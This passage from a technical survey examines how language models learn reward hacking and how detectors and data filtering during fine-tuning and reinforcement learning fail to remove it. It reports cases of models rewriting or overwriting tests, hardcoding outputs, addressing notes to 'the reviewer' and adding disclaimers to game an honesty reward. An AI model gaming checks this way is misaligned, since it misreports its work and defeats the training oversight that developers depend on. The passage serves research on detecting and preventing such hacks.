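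| Deception probe, middle | 51% | 9.6% | 1.55 | 2.71 |
| Deception probe, loose | 88% | 39.7% | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Judge: GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 0.98 | 1.72 |
| Judge: Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 0.97 | 1.69 |
| Judge: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Judge: Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The middle probe setting catches half the hacks, but hacking would still become more common. The loose setting, which discards 40% of the honest answers, would make hacking rarer at the higher solve rate. Someone who chooses a threshold to keep false alarms low could easily end up with a filter that makes hacking more common.

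Qwen3 235B's factor is too close to 1 to tell whether it is above or below. Judging by the reported accuracy, the test set contained roughly 580 hacks, so sampling error alone could put the factor anywhere from about 0.86 to 1.08. Wong and colleagues also measured these rates on a mix of answers from the original model and from runs that had ended in hacking, not specifically on answers that had earned the reward, so the factors are rough guides.

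The same condition appears in reinforcement learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with a noisy checker that accepts good answers at a rate TPR and bad answers at a rate FPR. The share *p* of bad answers changes over time as

d*p*/d*t* = −η · (TPR − FPR) · *p*²(1 − *p*)² / σ(*p*),

where η sets the speed of learning and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. Bad answers die out if TPR is larger than FPR and take over if it is smaller. Now count every honest attempt as good and every hack as bad, and suppose that flagged answers earn nothing. The reward check and the detector together accept honest attempts at rate *s*(1 − *f*) and hacks at rate 1 − *r*, which gives exactly the break-even condition above.

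Under this model of GRPO, though, a rare hack spreads very slowly at first because of the *p*² in the equation, whereas in rejection fine-tuning its odds grow by the same factor however rare it is.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory's prediction on real test suites that accept some wrong programs. Reinforcement learning did not make the wrong-but-accepted programs more common in any of the three model families, and in one family they declined slightly. This is reassuring for ordinary gaps in a test suite, because a wrong program is still less likely to pass than a right one. But a trick like overwriting the tests always passes, while two thirds of honest attempts fail, so the result offers little reassurance about such tricks.

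### Three rounds with a hack the detector never catches

A single recall figure averages over different kinds of hack, and some may be much harder to catch than others. Suppose a policy's attempts are initially 79% honest, 20% hacks of a familiar kind, and 1% hacks of a second kind. The detector catches 80% of the familiar hacks and none of the second kind. Honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, and the detector's false-positive rate is 5%.

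In each round, the filter keeps 33.25% of the honest attempts, 20% of the familiar hacks and all of the uncaught hacks. After the first round, the three shares are in the ratio 0.2627 : 0.04 : 0.01, and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives the new policy. The same steps give the later rounds:

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 79.0% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 71.5% |
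| Familiar hacks | 20.0% | 12.8% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Uncaught hacks | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 24.6% |
| All hacks | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| Flagged, if the detector runs on every answer | 20.0% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 6.7% |

A developer who watches the share of flagged answers sees it fall by two thirds, while the true hacking rate rises from 21% to 28.5%. The first round does help, so even a careful audit after it would show progress. A fourth round would raise uncaught hacks to about 50%, and a fifth to about 75%.

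The detector's overall recall also falls, even though the detector doesn't change. At the start it catches 76% of all hacks, above the 67% needed. After three rounds it catches 11%, because most of the hacks are now of the kind it can't detect. A recall figure from before training therefore applies only to the first round.

Starting with fewer uncaught hacks delays the problem only a little. The ratio of uncaught hacks to honest attempts triples every round, so a kind of hack that started out a hundred times rarer would reach the same level only about four rounds later.

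If the policy copied the filtered distribution of answers exactly, the growth would stop after the first round, because every answer it wrote would already pass both checks and a second filter would remove nothing. The growth continues because a language model generalises from its training examples. It may learn to attempt a problem honestly without learning to solve it, so many of its new honest attempts fail and the filter removes them, while the uncaught hack works every time.

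#### What the theory of repeated curation predicts

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens in the long run when a model keeps training on selected samples of its own output. They had image generators in mind, where a user sees K images and picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. An image with reward *r*(*x*) has a chance of selection proportional to exp(*r*(*x*)). When K is very large, each round gives

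*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)) / (average of exp(*r*) under *p*ₜ).

The next model's average exp(*r*) is higher by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(*r*), so the average can stop rising only when that variance is zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if the first model gives nonzero probability to samples with the highest reward, the process converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those samples.

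In rejection fine-tuning, the chance of surviving the filter takes the place of exp(*r*). After *t* rounds, the share of each kind of answer is proportional to its starting share times its survival rate to the power *t*. The survival rates in the example are 0.3325, 0.2 and 1, so in the long run the policy writes only uncaught hacks. Ferbach and colleagues also show that when the best of K samples is kept, one round can't multiply any sample's probability by more than K, so a round of picking the best of 4 can change the policy less than a round of picking the best of 64.

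Mixing in other data slows this down. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if samples from a reference model or real dataset make up a large enough part of every training set, the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of that reference. If half of every training set in the example consisted of solutions known to be honest, such as ones written by people, the share of uncaught hacks would still grow, but it would level off at about 25% of answers instead of approaching 100%. It would shrink only if the known honest solutions made up more than two thirds of every training set.

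The analysis assumes that the selection rule is fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends it to preferences that change with the model, and lists drifting preferences and a collapse in diversity as the risks. A detector refitted after each round is a similar case. GRIFT, for example, reclusters the current policy's answers at every checkpoint, so what it flags can change as the policy does.

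### How real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the policy reproduces the mix of hacks and honest attempts in its training set. A short fine-tuning run will usually move the policy only part of the way toward that mix, which brings the factor closer to 1. Training may also raise the honest solve rate *s*, and any increase lowers the recall needed in the next round. Honest solutions therefore have some chance of increasing faster than hacks.

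Some hacks also fail, and if hacks earn the reward at rate *u*, the factor becomes *u*(1 − *r*) / (*s*(1 − *f*)). The pass rates given earlier for the Qwen Team's hardened environment imply that, without a detector, the factor is roughly 0.68 for tampering and 1.2 for retrieving a ready-made solution, both compared with attempts overall. Hardening an environment so that hacks often fail therefore lowers the recall the detector needs.

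The most misleading assumption is probably the single solve rate. Suppose that half the prompts are easy, with a 65% honest solve rate, and half are hard, with a 5% solve rate. The average is still 35%. The policy writes 1,000 answers to each half, 20% of them hacks, and the detector has 80% recall and 5% false positives:

| | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks kept | 40 | 40 |
| Honest solutions kept | 494 | 38 |
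| Residual hack rate | 7.5% | 51.3% |
| Factor for the odds of hacking | 0.32 | 4.2 |

Over both halves together, 13.1% of the kept answers are hacks, the same as if every prompt had a solve rate of 35%. On the hard prompts, more than half of the kept answers are hacks, even though the overall rate makes the filter look effective. A policy that can tell hard problems from easy ones could learn to solve the easy ones and hack the rest.

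It makes sense, then, to calculate the residual hack rate separately for groups of prompts of similar difficulty. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also warns against relying on averages when checking a reward. It found that the tasks whose tests let wrong programs through were largely the same for different model families, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75. A list of the leaky tasks for one model should therefore be useful for others.

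### Which prompts remain

If a developer takes the same number of samples for every prompt, each prompt's weight in the training set is proportional to Z(*x*), the share of its answers that pass both checks. Hard prompts get less weight even before the detector runs, because few of their answers earn the reward. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a large set of filtered solutions to competition maths problems. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set, but 51.1% of those problems had no correct answer in the filtered set, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the answers.

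Loopholes can hide this shift, because hacks earn the reward on hard prompts too. In the example with two halves, the hard prompts supply 25% of the rewarded answers (240 out of 960). Most of those are hacks, so the detector removes most of them, and the hard prompts supply only 12.7% of the training set (78 out of 612). An accurate detector therefore leaves data with fewer hacks but also a smaller share of hard prompts. A prompt may disappear altogether if nearly all of its rewarded answers were hacks.

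Tong and colleagues' remedy is to keep sampling until each prompt has a fixed number of correct answers (they used 40) or reaches a cap on tries. A second version collects more correct answers for harder prompts, up to 192 for the hardest. Both versions outperformed ordinary rejection fine-tuning on maths benchmarks. Their filter compared final answers with known solutions, and the prompts had no planted loophole.

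When the policy can hack, collecting a fixed number of answers per prompt can leave a larger share of hacks in the data than making a fixed number of tries. In the two-halves example, collecting 40 answers takes about 75 tries on an easy prompt and 513 on a hard one. The two halves then have equal weight, so the residual hack rate is the average of 7.5% and 51.3%, or 29.4%, compared with 13.1% for a fixed number of tries. The extra sampling on hard prompts produces more honest solutions, but also more hacks that the detector misses. Collecting even more answers for the hardest prompts would increase the share of hacks further.

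The extreme case is a problem that the policy can't solve honestly. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule that tries each problem 2 times, then retries the unsolved ones 10 times and the still unsolved ones 100 times. If 20% of the answers are hacks and the detector misses 20% of those, each try has a 4% chance of producing a hack that gets through. Over all 112 tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 99%. The problem would then count as solved, and every training example for it would be a hack.

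### Which honest answers remain

A detector wrongly flags some kinds of honest answers more often than others. For example, a judge that tends to treat test code as a sign of hacking will flag honest programs that print a few test cases more often than honest programs that don't. Suppose that it flags 30% of the first kind and 2% of the second. Each round multiplies the odds of the first kind against the second by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. If 20% of honest answers print test cases at the start, about 8% will do so after three rounds, even though nobody intended to remove the habit. Other detectors would remove different honest answers. TRACE flags answers that could have earned the reward early in their reasoning, so it may discard honest solutions to problems that are very easy for the policy.

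Ferbach and colleagues saw an effect of this kind with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round of retraining, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those a classifier labelled most confidently. They did not select by class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more uneven over the rounds. When they mixed real photographs into each training set, the proportions stayed roughly even while the average confidence still rose.

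The reward check also changes the style of the answers. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on all 1,000 reasoning traces with training on the 421 that reached the correct answer. Filtering removed many of the long, exploratory attempts at difficult problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths contest was 43.3% with the filtered set and 50.0% with the full one, and on HMMT 2025, another contest, it was 33.3% and 53.3%. Some of the difference may come from the filtered set being less than half the size, and each contest has only a few dozen problems, so the scores are imprecise. Still, failed attempts can evidently contain useful reasoning, and rejection fine-tuning discards all of them.

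Kruszewski and colleagues argue that filtering does not itself make the accepted answers less varied, because it preserves their relative probabilities. They attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to the way it approximates the filtered distribution. Reinforcement learning in effect minimises the reverse KL divergence, which penalises a policy for writing rejected answers but hardly penalises it for ignoring some of the accepted ones. Rejection fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises leaving out any accepted answer. In their theorem-proving experiments, a model trained with GRPO did much better than the original model with one try per problem, but the original model overtook it at 16 tries, and on one problem the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

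By this argument, rejection fine-tuning should preserve more of the policy's range than reinforcement learning does. But the forward KL divergence treats a missed hack like any other accepted answer, so training that helps the model keep rare honest solutions also helps it keep rare hacks.

Repeated rounds and small samples reduce diversity in any case. If one honest method succeeds 60% of the time and another 20%, the ratio of the first to the second triples every round, just as uncaught hacks gain on honest attempts. A method that appears in one answer out of 200 has only an 8% chance of appearing in 16 samples, and if it doesn't appear, the training set for that prompt won't include it.

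### Why leaving hacks out only weakly discourages them

A flagged hack, like a failed answer, loses probability only because the kept answers gain it, and that pressure can be weak.

Consider the point where an answer has finished its solution and the policy either stops or starts to define its own `run_tests()`. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores at this point were free to move independently, a step of supervised training would change the score of token *j* by

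η(*q*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ),

where *p*ⱼ is the policy's current probability for the token, *q*ⱼ is the share of training examples that continue with it, and η is the learning rate. If the filter has removed every overwritten test function, *q*ⱼ is zero for the hack, and its score falls by η*p*ⱼ. A hack with a probability of 20% gets a push of 0.2η, and one with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.01η. The pressure fades as the hack becomes rarer, which makes the last few percent slow to remove. If the training set still contains some hacks, the push disappears once *p*ⱼ has fallen to *q*ⱼ, and training then holds the hack at that level.

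The formula is the same for every token that the training examples don't use, so the update pushes down an unusual but honest continuation as hard as an equally likely hack. Most of the hacking answer isn't pushed down at all, because an answer that overwrites the tests may begin with the same imports, class and function names as an honest one. Training on honest answers makes this shared opening more likely and discourages the hack only where the two answers diverge.

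A prompt with no kept answers contributes no training examples. These tend to be the hard prompts, where hacking increases reward the most. Whether the policy stops hacking on them depends entirely on how it generalises from the easier prompts that remain.

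## Building the filtered set and fine-tuning on it

A developer may use a filtered training set to repair a model that has begun to hack, or to train a model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning. The procedure is much the same in both cases, but how many leftover hacks are acceptable depends heavily on what happens after fine-tuning.

### Choosing a checkpoint to repair

Wang and colleagues used GRIFT, their gradient-based detector, to test filtering out reward hacks before fine-tuning. They stopped the reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at step 10 on BigMath and step 20 on code, before reward hacking became dominant.

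Stopping later would have made the repair harder, because filters leave more hacks behind when hacks are common. The policy also gets worse at the task itself. When Wang and colleagues let the BigMath run continue, true accuracy fell from 30.5% to 5.7%. But if training stops much earlier, the policy will have learned less from the honest part of its training.

The period when a checkpoint is worth repairing can be short. Hacks made up roughly a quarter of the correct BigMath answers at step 10 (calculated below) and 92% of answers at step 20, so saving a checkpoint every ten steps would have produced only one worth repairing.

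A good stopping point for one run isn't reliable for the next. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. The onset varied between repeated runs with identical settings. It also depended on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of answers per prompt, and sampling more answers could make it earlier. A policy that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the onset. It therefore makes sense to save checkpoints often and measure the share of hacks during the run, rather than pick a step in advance.

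Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that uses a few small runs to predict when hacking will begin in others. Fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model with a relative error of 11.3%. They then used it to choose four prompt orders, and hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four baseline orders. Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many of the other orders did, possibly because this groups the hard problems at the end, where few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

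A developer can also go back to a checkpoint from before the hacking and fix the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes doing this in February 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned the behaviour.

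Going back to an earlier checkpoint leaves no hacks to filter, but the developer has to find the loophole and be able to close it. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026, reward hacks and misconfigurations had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. Some loopholes are also part of the task, such as guessing on a multiple-choice test. Repairing the later checkpoint makes most sense when the loophole is unknown or hard to remove.

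### Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning

From the chosen checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Sample answers to the training prompts.
2. Keep the answers that earn the proxy reward.
3. Run the detector and drop the answers it flags.
4. Draw a random subset of the rewarded answers, of the same size as the filtered set, to use as a control.
5. Fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on each set, with identical settings.
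6. Test both copies on prompts where the loophole doesn't work.

In step 1, Wang and colleagues sampled over the full training set (24,379 problems for BigMath) with the same setup as in reinforcement learning. Leaving the leaked answer in the prompt means more hacks reach the detector, but it also produces useful examples in which the model works the problem out anyway. A developer who knows where the leak is could remove it and sample from clean prompts instead, which would make the detector largely unnecessary.

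The detector's running time may limit how many answers can go through step 3. Wang and colleagues report that GRIFT takes 2.8 minutes per answer. At that rate, running it on 10,000 rewarded answers would take about 19 days on a single machine.

A developer can drop every answer that scores above a threshold, or keep a fixed number of answers with the lowest scores. Keeping a fixed number sets the size of the training set in advance, but the set may include many hacks if hacks are common. Using a threshold may leave too little data.

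In step 5, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs, or passes through the data, so the model trained on every missed hack five times. On BigMath and code they used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with batches of 128 and 64 answers respectively. They fine-tuned the checkpoint that had begun to hack, which keeps what it learned from reinforcement learning, including some of the hacking. Fine-tuning the original model on the same data would avoid this inherited hacking, but the missed hacks in the data could still teach the model to hack.

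### How well the repair worked

The table gives the results on maths and code. Wang and colleagues report the two accuracies. Subtracting true accuracy from accuracy with the leak gives the share of test problems the model got right by hacking. Dividing that share by accuracy with the leak gives hacks as a share of correct answers.

| | BigMath: true accuracy | BigMath: accuracy with leak | BigMath: hacks among correct answers | Code: true accuracy | Code: accuracy with leak | Code: hacks among correct answers |
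|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 42.0% | 27% | 19.6% | 49.5% | 60% |
| Continued reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 67.9% | 92% | 16.2% | 81.9% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on a random subset | 32.0% | 45.8% | 30% | 15.9% | 54.6% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 47.1% | 26% | 15.4% | 67.2% | 77% |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 45.7% | 19% | 23.3% | 32.8% | 29% |
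| Trained without the leak | 48.4% | – | – | 36.5% | – | – |

The shares for continued reinforcement learning, 92% and 80%, are close to the 92% and 81% that Wang and colleagues measured late in those runs, so the subtraction seems to work.

GRIFT produced the best repaired model on both tasks, but it closed only about 37% (BigMath) and about 22% (code) of the gap between the starting checkpoint and a model trained without the leak. A developer who can find and remove the leak would do better to retrain without it.

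Accuracy with the leak fell from 49.5% to 32.8% on code and rose from 42.0% to 45.7% on BigMath. True accuracy on BigMath rose by more, so the rise with the leak doesn't indicate more hacking. Hacks on BigMath fell from 27% to 19% of the correct answers, although this change is small enough to be chance. The drop in hacking on code is much too large to be chance.

The BigMath figures also give a rough idea of how far fine-tuning moves a model. About 12% of GRIFT's training set failed the counterfactual test, so a model that copied the set perfectly would have ended with about 12% hacks among its rewarded answers. The actual model went from 27% to 19%, about halfway to that level. The comparison isn't exact because the training prompts may be harder than the test problems.

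The AR-LSAT experiment, on law school logic questions, used Qwen3-4B and the same procedure. Test accuracy was 45.6% at the starting checkpoint, 44.3% with continued reinforcement learning, 48.3% with a random subset, 50.4% with TRACE and 53.5% with GRIFT. These scores are harder to interpret because the loophole is guessing and the test is also multiple-choice, so accuracy doesn't distinguish good guessing from good reasoning.

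### What the random subset controls for

Fine-tuning on correct answers can improve a model even if nobody filters out the hacks. The random subset measures this effect, so the difference between it and the filtered set shows what the detector added:

| | Gain of GRIFT over the starting checkpoint | Gain of GRIFT over the random subset |
|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 6.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Code | 3.7 points | 7.4 points |
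| AR-LSAT | 7.9 points | 5.2 points |

Comparing only with the starting checkpoint would have overstated the detector's usefulness on BigMath and AR-LSAT and understated it by half on code.

The control set should be the same size as the filtered set, because training on fewer examples can itself change the result. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Dockerless*, using a filter for correctness rather than hacking. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on all 16,000 of their collected attempts at software tasks, on a random 4,000, or on the 4,000 that their verifier ranked highest. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real software issues, the models solved 41.3%, 44.3% and 47.7% of the tasks, respectively. The verifier's selection therefore added 3.4 points over a random subset of equal size. The random subset itself gained 3.0 points over the full set, possibly because the smaller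 set meant less training on bad examples.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the models on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The model fine-tuned on the random 4,000 scored slightly lower than the model without fine-tuning (58.2% against 59.6%), while the one fine-tuned on the filtered 4,000 scored slightly higher (60.6%). This suggests that fine-tuning on unfiltered data can be worse than not fine-tuning, even without a planted loophole.

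Wang and colleagues don't give the sizes of their training sets, so part of GRIFT's advantage could come from the amount of data. The mix of problems could also matter, since a detector that removes many answers to hard problems leaves a set that is easier on average. A stricter control would randomly drop as many answers from each prompt as the detector did.

### Why weak filtering failed on code

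On code, training on either the random subset or TRACE's selection produced a model with lower true accuracy than the starting checkpoint. This is partly because hacks made up about 60% of that checkpoint's correct code answers, compared with 27% on BigMath. A random subset of the code answers therefore probably contained more hacks than honest solutions, and five epochs on it would mostly teach the model to hack.

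TRACE should have improved on this, but a detector lowers the share of hacks only if its recall is higher than its false-positive rate. If the two are equal, filtering does no better than removing examples at random, despite the extra work of running the detector. If recall is lower, filtering raises the share of hacks in the training set.

TRACE may have kept hacks more often than honest solutions. After training on its selection, the model got 67.2% of the code problems right with the leak, compared with 54.6% after training on the random subset. That difference, about 34 of 271 problems, is unlikely to be chance, and true accuracy was about the same. On BigMath, 29% of TRACE's selection failed the counterfactual test, roughly what a random subset would contain if the training answers resembled the test answers. TRACE had detected hacks well in its original experiments, so even a detector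 with good published results needs to be checked on the actual checkpoint before anyone fine-tunes on what it keeps.

The evidence that weak filtering reduced true accuracy is less firm. The drop from 19.6% to 15.9% amounts to ten problems, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points.

### How much weight the results can bear

The test sets were small, with 440 problems for BigMath, 271 for code and 230 for AR-LSAT. GRIFT beat the random subset by 22, 20 and 12 problems, respectively. If the two models' results were independent, the standard errors of these leads would be about 3.2, 3.4 and 4.7 percentage points, so only the code result would clearly stand out from chance on its own. But GRIFT led on all three, which together is fairly convincing evidence that its selection was better than a random one. Its 2.1-point lead over TRACE on BigMath could easily be due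 to chance.

Wang and colleagues kept only maths and code test problems that a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore weak evidence about problems that model can't solve, where the incentive to hack tends to be strongest. Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes but report no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much the results vary with the random seed. The policies had 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the maths and code loopholes were both leaked answers. Nobody has shown that the same repair works on a large agent that hacks in several ways.

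### Selecting by a reconstructed reward

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) applies a similar filter to models trained on human preferences, where there are no tests to pass. The hacks here are behaviors that raise a reward model's score without improving the answer, such as padding it or refusing harmless requests.

The method first reconstructs the reward by training a network to distinguish the model's answers from those of its earlier version. A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into features, and the method flags features that contribute unusually strongly to it on known hacks. This divides an answer's reward into a clean part and a hacking part.

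For each prompt, the filter samples several answers and picks the one with the highest value of

clean part − η × hacking part,

where η sets the strength of the penalty. The answer goes into the training set only if its hacking part is also below a fixed limit. The limit matters because the best of several bad answers may still be a hack. The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

In a test with a known true reward, filtering reduced the gap between the proxy and true rewards from 1.86 to 0.71. Using the same decomposition inside reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.41. Beigi and colleagues estimate that the filter provides about 80% of the benefit of the reinforcement learning version with half the compute. Finding the suspect features requires roughly 100 to 500 labeled hacks, so the filter suits known hacks better than new ones.

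### Filtering a teacher's answers before reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, developers often use distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on the answers of a stronger model, or teacher. If the teacher sometimes hacks, filtering its answers by the proxy reward, as is usual, leaves the successful hacks in the training data.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for measuring the effect. The model gets some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. For example, it might have to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. One file holds the problem and another holds the test, and the model returns edited versions of both. It can therefore solve the problem, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes.

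The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the expression solves the original problem. A program can check the true reward exactly with almost no compute, so Khalifa and colleagues could count every hack without relying on a judge.

They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. Roughly 190 of these (about 1.2%) were hacks. o4-mini occasionally cheated without being prompted to when it couldn't find a solution.

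The student models trained on this set for five epochs and then went through reinforcement learning on new problems. After fine-tuning alone, they almost never hacked, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had learned to exploit the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely next token and 85.0% with ordinary random sampling.

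Whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to hack depended on the fine-tuning data. When Khalifa and colleagues skipped distillation and went straight to reinforcement learning, only two of eight models learned to hack, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them.

The demonstrations may also have determined how the model hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, one of the tricks o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without demonstrations, changed the target instead. The models differ in size, so size may also explain part of the difference.

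The hacking also spread beyond the number puzzles. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, a judge model classified 38% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers that passed the visible tests as hacks, up from 3%. Here the model mostly hardcoded outputs rather than rewriting the test.

#### How the share of hacks affects the outcome

The hacking rate stayed low in some models throughout reinforcement learning. It was near zero for Llama-3.1-8B, even after training on the o4-mini set, and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. To find out whether smaller models had simply seen too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues made training sets of exactly 2,000 answers and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of them with hacks. They then ran the same reinforcement learning on three models with about 3 billion parameters each.

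Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three sets, but took longest to get there with the 5% set. With the 5% set, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both reached 45% to 52% with the other two sets.

The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B saw about 190 hacks in the original set and hacked less than 20% of the time after reinforcement learning. In the 5% set it saw only 100 hacks but went on to hack 80% of the time. The smaller set also had far fewer honest answers, so the model may have been worse at the puzzles and had more to gain from hacking. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work, which found that a roughly fixed number of bad examples was enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the dataset.

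Honest demonstrations may protect a model from learning to reward hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning without any demonstrations, and about 19% of the time after learning from demonstrations that were 95% honest. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a final evaluation and the second from a training curve, but the difference is large.

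No single percentage of hacks in the fine-tuning data is safe for every model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that, after supervised fine-tuning on hacks, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalised to hacking other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

#### Removing every hack

Khalifa and colleagues then removed all the hacks from the o4-mini set and repeated the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, even though the loophole was still open for the model to discover. The true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method they tried.

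The same filter would probably help less with a model that finds the loophole by itself, as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did. Clean demonstrations can't stop reinforcement learning from rewarding a hack the model discovers later.

The experiment also relied on an exact oracle, the program that checks the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the oracle has to run only once, on a fixed dataset, which takes less work than checking every answer during reinforcement learning. Most real tasks have no such oracle. A detector with 90% recall would have left about 19 hacks in the set, or 0.12%, and Khalifa and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 1.2%.

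In this environment, though, a simpler check, comparing the returned files with the originals, would have caught every hack, because a hack has to change the target, the numbers or the test. The oracle is essential only for hacks that change none of these.

#### Filters in current coding datasets

Developers of coding agents already filter teachers' answers for hacks that leave a trace. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), a collection of 207,489 recorded attempts at software tasks, used a script to examine every command an agent ran. It discarded any attempt that used banned commands for reading a project's history, such as `git reflog` and `git blame`, and applied further checks to `git log` and `git diff`. A programmer may have good reasons to use these commands, so the rule probably discards some honest work. With a large supply of attempts, it is reasonable to lose that work in order to catch copied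 solutions.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) closed a loophole before filtering its data. Its teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, sometimes looked up the fix in the project's history, so the developers removed the later history before collecting attempts. In a trial on 100 tasks, the share of valid attempts fell only from 31% to 30%. The developers then dropped low-quality successes, such as attempts that had modified the tests, reducing the set from about 14,600 to 14,100. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40.4% to 41.0%, a gain of three problems out of 500.

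Such a small gain could be chance, and *SWE-Lego* does not report whether the student hacked less. The benchmark score is also a poor measure of what the filter achieved. In Countdown-Code, the students showed almost no hacking after fine-tuning, and the damage appeared only during reinforcement learning.

### Why 1.2% did more damage than 12%

GRIFT's BigMath set contained about 12% hacks, ten times the share in the o4-mini set, yet true accuracy rose after fine-tuning. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues stopped there, whereas Khalifa and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning that still rewarded hacks.

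Supervised fine-tuning on a set with 1.2% hacks should not raise the hacking rate much above 1.2%. Reinforcement learning can raise it much further, because it keeps making a hack more likely as long as the hack gets more reward than the average answer.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard puzzle, and the only one to earn the reward is a hack. In GRPO, the hack has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failed answer about −0.4. If five of the other seven answers had solved the puzzle, the hack's advantage would be only about +0.6. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare hack most strongly on problems the model can't solve, which are also the problems on which o4-mini had demonstrated hacking.

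Even a very low starting rate gives reinforcement learning something to work with. A model that hacks 1.2% of the time would produce about three hacks in a batch of 32 prompts with eight answers each. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers gave a model with 1 billion parameters a hidden bonus for using a particular word in a story about an ancient forest. They repeated the experiment with different words:

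| Bonus word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Making the behaviour rarer delayed it but didn't prevent it. If hacks behave in the same way, a filter that removes most of them from a teacher's answers mainly delays hacking. That may be enough if the run is short or someone is watching for the first signs of it. But there are reasons not to use the table to predict when hacking will start. Using a bonus word is much easier than discovering an exploit, and Prime Intellect also found that the bonus took over more slowly when the model could still make steady progress on the stated task. Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate doesn't determine when hacking begins.

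More reinforcement learning on the same prompts would probably undo the GRIFT repair. After the repair, about 19% of the model's correct BigMath answers were still hacks. In the original run, hacks rose from about 27% to 92% of correct answers in ten steps. A developer who wants to continue training therefore needs to close the loophole first or keep a detector running during reinforcement learning.

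## Dropping, penalising or isolating flagged samples during reinforcement learning

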